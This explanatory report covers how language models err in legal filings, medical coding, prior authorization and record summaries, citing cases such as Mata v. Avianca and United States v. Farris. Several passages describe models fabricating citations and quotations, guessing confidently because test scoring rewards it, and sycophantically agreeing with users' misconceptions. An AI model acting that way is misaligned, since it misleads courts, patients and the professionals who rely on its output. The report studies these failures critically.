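# Safety failures of general-purpose language models in medical billing, prior authorization, court filings and records summarization

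## The tasks, the rules around them and the kinds of error

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very broad body of text and can write on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, lawyers, doctors, hospitals and insurers have used them for back-office work, the paperwork that supports a professional service, such as court papers, insurance claims, requests for approval and summaries of long files. Judges rely on this paperwork when they decide cases, as surgeons do when they operate, and a professional or organization is responsible for most of it.

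### Four tasks

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a court to throw out an eviction because the landlord gave notice too late. The lawyer files a brief, a written argument based on earlier court decisions. Each citation gives the name of a case, the volume and page where a reader can find it, and usually a short statement of what the court held. Traditionally, a junior lawyer or paralegal found the cases in a database and wrote a first draft, which a senior lawyer revised. A lawyer vouches for the brief by signing it. The judge, the judge's clerks and the landlord's lawyer then rely on it, at least until one of them looks up a cited case.

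Medical billing starts with a doctor's note. For example, a doctor sees a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, changes a prescription and writes a note of the visit. A medical coder then translates the note into codes for the insurance claim. In the United States, ICD-10-CM codes stand for diagnoses (E11.9 is type 2 diabetes without complications, I10 is high blood pressure) and CPT codes for procedures and services. The CPT code for an office visit also shows the visit level, which is a grade of the visit's complexity. The level sets the price, so insurers pay more for a visit coded 99214 than for one coded 99213.

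*AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how AI is now used at both steps. "Scribes" record the conversation and draft the note for the clinician to review. Coding tools suggest codes to the coder, and some newer ones may assign codes without a coder. The clinician signs the note, and the practice or hospital certifies the claim when submitting it. The insurer, or Medicare (the federal program mainly for people over 65), generally pays based on the codes without reading the note.

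Some treatments need prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval in advance. For example, an insurer may require six weeks of physical therapy before it will pay for an MRI scan for back pain. Someone at the doctor's office has to find the relevant facts in the chart and argue that the patient qualifies. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) explains that insurers have no direct access to the chart, so they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. The request goes out on the doctor's authority, and staff at the insurer review it. Doctors' offices now use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to evaluate them. Much of the insurers' software may be predictive algorithms rather than language models. These algorithms produce a score or a forecast, such as the date when a patient can safely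 leave a rehabilitation hospital. The public often cannot tell which type an insurer uses.

The last task is summarizing records. An elderly patient's three-week hospital stay may produce hundreds of pages of notes, test results and drug lists, which her family doctor will receive as a two-page summary. A hospital doctor, often a junior one, used to write these summaries, while paralegals and nurses at law firms did similar work on clients' medical files. A doctor signs a discharge summary, but many other summaries are unsigned. For example, when a model summarizes a chart just before an appointment, the summary may go straight to a reader who has no time to read the full chart.

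### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of documents. The developer then trains it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, to be an assistant that follows instructions.

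*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the resulting model as a predictor of plausible continuations rather than a store of verified facts. It also warns that later training induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. This matters when a lawyer asks for cases that support a position the lawyer has already chosen.

Why should fluent text so often be wrong in its details? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a mathematical answer. They compare writing a statement with an easier job, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can double as such a judge: count the statements to which it assigns a high probability as valid, and the rest as errors. Test it on a mix that is half valid statements and half random errors, and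 the following holds:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures the gap between the total probability the model gives to its high-probability statements and their true share. Both corrections are small when false answers far outnumber true ones and pretraining has gone well. So wherever a model cannot tell true from false, it will write falsehoods. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

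Legal citations and medical codes have a regular format, which a model learns very well. A citation has two parties, a volume and a page, and a code has a letter, some digits and a point. But the model has to memorize the specific numbers, because nothing about a dispute over a late eviction notice reveals that the decision is on page 412 of a particular volume. The training text repeats the right answer many times for a famous case or a common code, but it may not for an obscure one. The model can then produce a correctly formatted citation or code that refers to nothing.

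This bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the industry's own tests discourage that answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini (both 2025 models), but it got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

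If each wrong answer lost L points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeded L/(1+L), which is 75% for a three-point deduction. If this account is right, false answers result from how developers train and select models, and developers can reduce them, but until they do, a model's confident tone is poor evidence that a citation is real.

### What retrieval changes

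The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, software searches a database, such as one of court decisions or an insurer's coverage rules, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. This reduces fabrication because the model can copy a real citation instead of composing one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) agree but add that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no confident answer.

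Hudson de Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that systems with retrieval still make errors, but are more likely to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. The search component looks for passages similar in meaning to the question, but a legal rule's validity depends on dates and on its place in the statute, so a repealed version can match the question as well as the current one does. As an example of incompleteness, de Martim gives an item in the Brazilian constitution that only names religious bodies and temples. The ban on taxing them begins in the clauses above, which a search may not return. The argument is theoretical, and de Martim did not compare systems, but it also applies to billing. ICD-10-CM changes every October, so a tool that retrieves last year's list can pick a code that no longer exists.

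*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, adds more causes: passages on the right topic that lack the needed fact, documents that contradict each other, and long inputs in which the model misses information in the middle. An error can therefore start in the search, in the writing or in the interaction between them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) point out in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* that this makes it harder to diagnose than an error from a model without retrieval.

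Retrieval probably helps least when the model already has the source. A model that summarizes a chart or codes a visit may have the whole record in its input and still report it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the user's text "intrinsic" and note that search may not help with them.

### Chatbots, professional products and agents

A user of a chatbot such as ChatGPT types a request and copies out the answer. Unless the chatbot searches the web or the user supplies documents, the answer is based only on what the model learned in training. A professional product may use the same general model, but it adds software built for one trade. That software may retrieve case law from a licensed library or records from the patient's chart, fill in the trade's forms and run some checks.

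An agent carries out several steps without waiting for instructions in between. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives the example of a system that researches the law, drafts a document, identifies pitfalls and revises the draft. According to *SoK*, a false claim from an early step can become material for later ones, so that the error spreads and reinforces itself. A person who reviews only the finished document does not see the step where the error began.

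Legal professionals are more likely to use chatbots and other general-purpose AI tools than tools made for law. 8am (2026), a legal software company, surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals and found that 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, while 42% used tools made for law. Only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose tools, so some of this use probably happens outside any firm's system. The survey was conducted in September and October 2025 (LawNext, *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year*, 2026).

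Later surveys show the same trend. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers more than 700 lawyers, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI weekly. In Britain, LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports 94% adoption among 543 legal professionals in mid-2026. Among legal users of generative AI in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 80% used it for research, 73% for summarizing documents and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. Only 15% of respondents across all the professions surveyed said their organization used AI agents. The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend, because 8am, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters all sell AI to lawyers, and people who answer surveys about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

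The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. That figure covers every type of AI and every purpose. Far fewer physicians used AI for back-office tasks. According to O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), 28% of the nearly 1,700 physicians who responded used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, 28% used it to generate chart summaries, and 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Stanford Health Policy cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of 93 large health insurers used AI for some operational purpose, but that figure doesn't show how many used language models or how many used them to decide requests.

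### Four kinds of error

A fabrication is output that refers to something that does not exist, such as the decision cited in the tenant's brief, which no court issued. Quotations, diagnoses and codes can also be fabricated, and people often call all of these hallucinations. A fabricated case or code is fairly easy to expose because anyone who looks it up won't find it.

In a misstatement, the output misreports a real source or fact. For example, the request for the MRI scan states that the patient completed six weeks of physical therapy, but the chart shows two. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes the typical form in legal writing as a confident claim paired with a citation that does not support it. To find this error, somebody has to read the cited decision, not just look up the citation. Das and colleagues treat claims that the source contradicts as more severe than claims that it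 merely fails to support.

An omission is a fact that the task required but the output leaves out. The two-page discharge summary lists the patient's diagnoses correctly but does not mention that she started a blood thinner in her second week. The family doctor may find no false sentence in it, and would notice the gap only by already knowing about the drug or by going through the hundreds of pages that the summary was supposed to replace.

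The fourth kind, one-sided drift, does not show in any single document. Each output is defensible, but they all lean the same way. For example, some office visits could reasonably be coded either 99213 or 99214, and human coders disagree about them. If human coders would split 1,000 such visits evenly, a tool that always picks 99214 moves 500 of them to the higher price. If the difference is $40, the insurer pays $20,000 more for the same care, and an auditor who pulls any one of the claims will find a note that supports it. The tool has raised coding intensity, which is how severe or complex the codes make a group of patients or visits appear. The higher figure might be correct if the human coders had been missing real work. Checking this requires comparing many claims and having some independent view of how sick the patients were.

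### Why these errors count as safety failures

These errors could be treated as a quality-control problem. Clerks and coders made mistakes long before language models, and Stanford Health Policy notes that human reviewers and older algorithms both make frequent errors in processing claims. The fair comparison is therefore with the people and software that did the work before, and a model could do better than they did.

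Errors in this paperwork mostly harm people who did not choose the tool and cannot inspect its output. If a prior authorization request misreports a patient's therapy, she may wait weeks for a scan or get a denial she never appeals. A client can lose time or a good argument. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal criminal appeal, the defendant had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs after his first lawyer filed AI-drafted ones without properly checking them. GAO warns that inaccurate notes and codes can harm patients or misstate what insurers owe. Tools that capture more diagnoses and services can also raise health spending, part of which taxpayers fund through Medicare.

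Errors also spread from one task to the next, because the output of one is the input of another. If a scribe's draft changes "her mother had a stroke" to say that the patient had the stroke, and the doctor signs it, the coder can bill for that history, the office can cite it in a request for approval, and the next summary can list it among her conditions. By then three documents repeat the error, and the next doctor has little reason to doubt them.

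## Preparing a court filing

Preparing a court filing takes five steps: researching the law, drafting the document, checking the citations, signing the document and filing it. In the tenant's case, research means finding earlier decisions in which a late notice defeated an eviction. The drafter turns each decision into a sentence or two of argument, often with a quotation. Checking the citations, which American lawyers call cite-checking, means confirming that each case exists and that no later court has overruled it, comparing every quotation with the original, and reading enough of the decision to see whether it supports the argument.

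False authority usually enters a filing during research or drafting. During research, a chatbot asked for helpful cases may invent some, and the AI answer at the top of a web search may also include invented cases. During drafting, a model that has the right cases may still attribute quotations or holdings to them that they do not contain. Signing and filing add no new legal authority, so any error present at those steps was either missed during checking or never checked for. Checking can also make things worse if the lawyer asks the same model whether its cases are real.

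### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known incident of a language model inventing court decisions cited in a filing was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such errors, gives the main facts. The passenger's lawyers had to answer a motion to dismiss, but their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they asked ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations and citations to further cases.

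When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

The names of the invented cases now appear in the databases lawyers use for checking, because Castel's opinion names them and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both carry that opinion. A search for *Varghese* therefore returns a real document. Anyone who reads it learns that the case is fake, but a hurried person, or a program that treats any match as proof, could conclude that the case exists. Law librarians now face the question of how the databases should represent hallucinated authority, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026)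 discusses the method they have chosen.

### United States v. Farris

In *Mata*, looking up the case names would have exposed the problem. *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on April 3, 2026, shows that a filing can go wrong even when all the names are real. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and appealed the trial judge's decision to increase his offense level under the federal Sentencing Guidelines for leading others in the crime. His lawyer, whom the court had appointed at public expense, had practiced for 40 years without discipline.

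The Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyer to explain how he had prepared the two briefs. By his account, a staff member uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI product, which produced a first draft. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to it in the same file. He repeated the process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, and he had never used it this way for an appeal.

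The judges' first clue was the name of the file he had submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results." They then compared the brief with its sources and found these discrepancies:

| Authority | What the brief said | What the source says |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines | A quotation saying that mere presence or knowledge does not make a person a participant | The quotation does not appear |
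| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed a similar increase; a quotation says that "simply facilitating the offense" is insufficient | The court upheld the increase; the quotation does not appear |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court threw out an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant directed anyone | The court threw it out over a counting rule; the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor; the quotation does not appear |

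The brief therefore contained three fabricated quotations and two misstatements of what courts had decided. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so the quotations were probably not real ones with the wrong citations. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false content and that he had not adequately reviewed it. The reply brief repeated two of the three quotations.

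These errors are harder to spot than those in *Mata* because looking up the citation, the quickest check, doesn't reveal them. A Westlaw search for the *Washington* citation brings up the right case, from the right court and on the right subject. A citator, the database feature that shows whether later courts have overruled or criticized a decision, would not help because it doesn't check what a brief says about the case. Searching the opinion for the quoted words would expose the false quotation in about a minute, but somebody has to read the decision to discover that the court had upheld the increase.

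The error in *Anthony* is even harder to catch. The court did throw out an increase, as the brief says, but the brief gives the wrong reason, and a checker who only skimmed the result would miss the mistake. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should look for this kind of failure. They should check not only that a citation is real but that the authority supports the particular claim, given the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of source. For example, a sentence from a dissent can be genuine and accurately quoted and still not state the law.

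The lawyer spent six hours on the draft without finding these errors. He described the time as supplementing the draft, and a person can spend a long time improving an argument without opening a single cited case. The false quotations were also short, sounded like a court, and supported his client, so he may have seen less reason to recheck them than he would an awkward passage. This explanation is partly a guess, because the court did not break down the six hours, but it suggests that time spent on a draft is a poor measure of how well anyone checked it.

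The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool from an established legal publisher, rather than a consumer chatbot, and the judges warned that the risk remains with such tools. In another example, in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models behave when no legal authority exists.

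### Tests of legal research tools

The Sixth Circuit supported its warning with the best-known test of these products, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose title refers to some vendors' advertising claims. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three tools that use retrieval (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, to OpenAI's GPT-4. They preregistered the study, fixing its design before they saw any results. They included some questions with a false premise to see whether the tools would correct it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so the test covered errors like those in *Farris* as well as invented cases.

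The legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 did worse, which supports the case for retrieval. The legal products were still wrong too often for anyone to file their answers unchecked. Suppose a lawyer asks ten questions for one brief, and each answer has a 17% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is false is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Real errors probably cluster on hard questions, which would make the figure lower for an average brief.

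These results describe 2024 products that vendors have since rebuilt, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of current error rates. The same caution applies to an older test by Dahl and colleagues (2024), which asked general-purpose models about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that the test found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and colleagues asked different questions, so the gap between the two studies' rates does not measure the benefit of retrieval.

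There is limited evidence on whether newer models have solved the problem of hallucinated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is surprising for a much more capable model, but it fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. A model can get better at legal reasoning and still guess at page numbers. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and neither this comparison nor the one by Magesh and colleagues gives an error rate for the products that lawyers were using at the end of 2026.

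People without lawyers may get worse answers than lawyers do from the same model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that they often describe their problem in everyday words, leave out facts that matter, or start from a popular misconception about the law. The model may then accept the misconception and build on it. For example, if a tenant asks for cases proving that a landlord can never evict anyone in winter, the model may supply them. The paper presents this effect as plausible but did not measure it. The people who appear in the court records suggest that the worry is reasonable.

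### Who files false citations

Charlotin's database is the main record of these incidents. It lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on false AI-generated content, usually citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with some 90% from that year. The database listed 1,455 decisions by May 17, 2026, and *Commit or Abstain?*, from October, put the total at 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

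Some of that growth comes from better searching. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, but if 1,264 of the current 2,203 date from 2026, then 939 are older. Charlotin apparently added more than 200 of those older decisions after 2025.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026 and sorted the American entries by who had made the error. Of 1,492 entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves (pro se litigants) and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. About 20 involved others, including experts, judges and prosecutors. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

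*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, examines the American cases in the database that involved lawyers or paralegals, from June 2023 to October 7, 2025. Pfefferkorn had 114 cases after removing a duplicate and two that turned out to have no lawyer. She identified the responsible lawyers from the court orders and then looked up the size of their firms, sometimes having to guess that a lawyer worked alone.

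The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, since some cases had lawyers from more than one. Half (65) were lawyers practicing alone and another 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so the two groups together made up 90%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them was responsible for four within 30 days.

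Courts named the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. Some version of ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's tools in six, Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and the Lexis tools in three each. A year later, by Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers named the tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned chatbots but let its lawyers trust a legal product would therefore still see some of these errors.

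Pfefferkorn thinks small practices stand out because their lawyers are short of time and support staff. That seems plausible, since a large firm can have a junior lawyer or a librarian check every citation and may catch the same errors before anyone outside sees them. But small practices also make up much of the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for much of the list even if all lawyers were equally careless. Large firms also appear in the records, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as late as April 2026.

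In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) writes that he knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected the technology to have largely fixed the problem by now. The list reached 100 entries in October 2026. People representing themselves made up 64% of the entries, lawyers and their teams 18%, and mixed or unclear cases the rest. Nearly half the entries came from the Employment Tribunal (24%) and the First-tier Tribunal (21%), which hears appeals on matters such as immigration and tax.

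Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in a separate search of published judgments, found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The totals do not conflict, because the Bureau covered only one year and two of the UK's nations. In one of its cases, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

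### What the counts leave out

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose by 74% from 2025 to mid-October 2026. That would mean a lower error rate if lawyers' AI-assisted filings doubled in that time, but a higher one if they grew only slightly. The surveys of lawyers' AI use make rapid growth in such filings likely, but they don't count filings. Without those counts, these lists also can't show whether a lawyer or a self-represented tenant is more likely to file a false citation, or whether ChatGPT is worse than Claude, since ChatGPT may appear in more entries simply because more people use it.

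The lists also contain only errors that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about. An opponent who finds a fake case may just phone the other side, who withdraws it. Lee suspects that the known British cases are a small fraction of the total, because many lower courts never publish their decisions. Invented cases are also easier to expose than misstated holdings, so cases like *Farris* probably make up a larger share of all errors than of those listed.

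In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number rose each year. This gives some independent support for the upward trend, although their count too includes only filings in which someone identified the fabrication.

Some entries may not involve AI at all. Charlotin includes cases in which the court only implied that AI was responsible, and some in which a party alleged it but nobody confirmed it. By Vaquill's count, 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool as "Implied." Lee likewise warns that an entry in the British list does not establish that anyone used AI.

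*State v. Smith* shows how hard it can be to determine where fictitious citations came from. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer agreed that the cases did not exist and admitted that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got there, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and did not determine the citations' source.

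The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case in its tracker of AI incidents and named generative AI as the system responsible, even though the entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the listing broke the tracker's own rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

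AI may have been involved despite her denial. She may have copied the passage from somebody who used it, or taken the citations from an AI answer in a web search without thinking of that as using AI. In *Prososki v. Regan*, another Nebraska appeal, this one over a divorce, the state Supreme Court recorded that the opposing party blamed AI for numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. An opponent has an interest in blaming AI, just as a lawyer in trouble has an interest in denying its use. The strongest cases for studying how language models fail are those like *Farris*, in which the lawyer admitted using a named tool and described the steps.

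### Prosecutors and judges

Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the database up to October 2025. England had two known incidents in 2026, both involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases there. The more troubling one concerned a boy who was 11 at the time of an alleged offense. In April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the case against him and wrote up the reasons, referring three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*. Six days later, a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue.

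*CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutor who cited a nonexistent decision, *R v J*, in a case against a boy. His lawyers discovered the error after the CPS sent them the record on October 7, less than two weeks before a High Court hearing on their challenge to the prosecution. The prosecutor told the court that the citation was a mistake and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The CPS told the *Guardian* that the error came from legal research on the internet, and the newspaper understood that a web search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The High Court's judgment does not mention AI or explain how the error occurred, so the AI explanation depends on the *Guardian*'s reporting.

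If the *Guardian* is right, the false authority entered during research, and the prosecutor may never have decided to use AI. The CPS said it had a strict policy that kept AI out of legal decisions and required human checks. Such a policy is hard to apply when an ordinary search engine puts a model's answer above its results.

Replacing the false citation with a real one did not end the dispute either. The boy's lawyers argued that the legal propositions in the record could not be found in *R v JTB* and were wrong in law. An invented case comes with an invented holding, which can remain in the text after the case name is removed. Vaquill reports that in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers deleted the fake cases from their filing but left the statements of law in place, and a federal court in Oregon held that this was not a correction.

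The High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), they asked whether any principle that the record drew from the false case was wrong in law. The boy's barrister disputed some of these principles, but the judges rejected the criticisms. The prosecutor had apparently cited a nonexistent case for rules that the court considered acceptable. That was luck, and the boy's lawyers still had to spend part of the run-up to the hearing on a case that nobody could find.

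In the other incident, prosecutors cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court for an extradition appeal, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). The fake cases were discovered before the hearing, and the judge said they had no effect on the argument or the judgment.

AI can also distort the evidence that reaches a court. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A judge who reads such a statement takes it for the victim's own account and has no case citation to check. Only the prompt or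 the original interviews would show how much of it came from the model.

Judges can make the same mistakes as lawyers. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that AI had contributed to error-filled rulings they had since withdrawn. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his office's rules. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. In both cases the draft went out before the usual review.

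Invented cases can also enter a ruling when a lawyer drafts it. American judges often ask the winning side to write the order and then sign it, sometimes with few changes. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, which stood until the wife won her appeal.

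## Assigning billing codes from a medical record

Assigning billing codes takes some lookup and a good deal of judgment. Language models have become better at the lookup, but they still disagree with expert coders on many records, and expert coders often disagree with each other. An insurer that rarely reads the medical notes can pay for unsupported codes for a long time, whereas a judge who doubts a brief can open the cases it cites.

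### From the note to the claim

A coder finds diagnoses mainly in progress notes, test results and the list of diagnoses at discharge, and procedures in the surgeon's operative notes, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management*, a review of the field. The coder then follows official guidelines to decide which conditions belong on the claim. A note may mention a dozen, including some that the doctor only suspected or that the patient had years ago. For each condition included, the coder looks for the most specific ICD-10-CM code that the record supports.

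The coder next assigns CPT codes for what the doctor did. Some need a modifier, two extra characters that add a detail such as the side of the body. The coder also links procedures to the diagnoses that explain them. *Contemporary Use of Common Procedural Terminology (CPT) Codes for Surgical Management* notes that most surgical codes require this link. Software and staff then check the claim against the insurer's rules and send it. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* that each stage can add errors, especially when different people handle the stages with different tools.

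Someone who pastes a note into a chatbot and asks for the codes relies on the model for every step before that last check. A professional product can divide the work. For example, it can ask the model to find the conditions, then search a code list itself for candidates, and then ask the model to choose among them.

### A lost "right"

Carpal tunnel syndrome is pressure on a nerve at the wrist, which makes the hand numb or weak. Suppose a surgeon relieves it in a patient's right hand and writes "right carpal tunnel release" in the operative note. ICD-10-CM has four codes for the condition, and they differ only in the side:

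| Side | ICD-10-CM code |
|---|---|
| Right | G56.01 |
| Left | G56.02 |
| Both | G56.03 |
| Unspecified | G56.00 |

The CPT code is the same for either hand. For the usual open operation it is 64721, which *Menopausal hormone therapy and the incidence of carpal tunnel syndrome* gives as "neuroplasty and/or transposition; median nerve at carpal tunnel." The modifier shows the side, RT for right or LT for left, so the correct claim pairs G56.01 with 64721-RT.

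A model that misses the word "right" will pick G56.00, the unspecified-side code, which is accurate but omits the side stated in the note. The federal coding guidelines for fiscal year 2026 say that unspecified-side codes "should rarely be used." Coders may take the side from another clinician's documentation, or ask the doctor when it is unclear. If the model picks G56.02 instead, the claim reports an operation on the right hand for a disease in the left. Looking up the codes would not catch either mistake, because both codes are real.

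People also leave out the side of the body. In *Revision Carpal Tunnel Release Following Endoscopic Compared With Open Decompression*, the researchers could read the side from the modifier only when there was one, and otherwise used software to search the operative records for it. *Testing proposed quality measures for treatment of carpal tunnel syndrome* recommends adding G56.03, the code for the condition in both hands, to a proposed quality measure that had left out these patients. The problem also extends well beyond hands, since more than 200 new injury codes that took effect in October 2025 add details such as depth and side (American Society of Plastic Surgeons, 2025).

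*Assessing Large Language Models for Clinical Coding in Hand Surgery*, published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* in August 2026, tested how often chatbots assign the correct billing codes. HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), an article on a website for medical coders, summarizes the results. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini for the diagnosis and procedure codes for 90 charts, which came from three surgeons and covered three common hand operations, including carpal tunnel release. The models gave the correct procedure (CPT) code 91.5% of the time, but the correct diagnosis (ICD-10) code only 23.9% of the time. The most common ICD-10 error was omitting the side of the body or getting it wrong.

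The carpal tunnel codes may explain why the two scores are so far apart. A model that recognizes the operation has only a few common CPT codes to choose from, and the same code covers either hand, but the diagnosis code depends on which hand is affected. Four standard prompting techniques made no meaningful difference. A prompt that stressed the side raised ICD-10 accuracy, but apparently to only 40%, so the models must have been making other mistakes as well. These models were old by 2026, particularly ChatGPT 3.5, and the 23.9% is not an estimate for current ones.

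### Recalling a code and coding a chart

Much of the pessimism about language models as medical coders comes from *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, by Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 27,000 codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year of billing, then gave several models each code's official description and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, with 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of CPT codes exactly right. No model reached 50% on any code system. About one in eight of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers was a code that does not exist.

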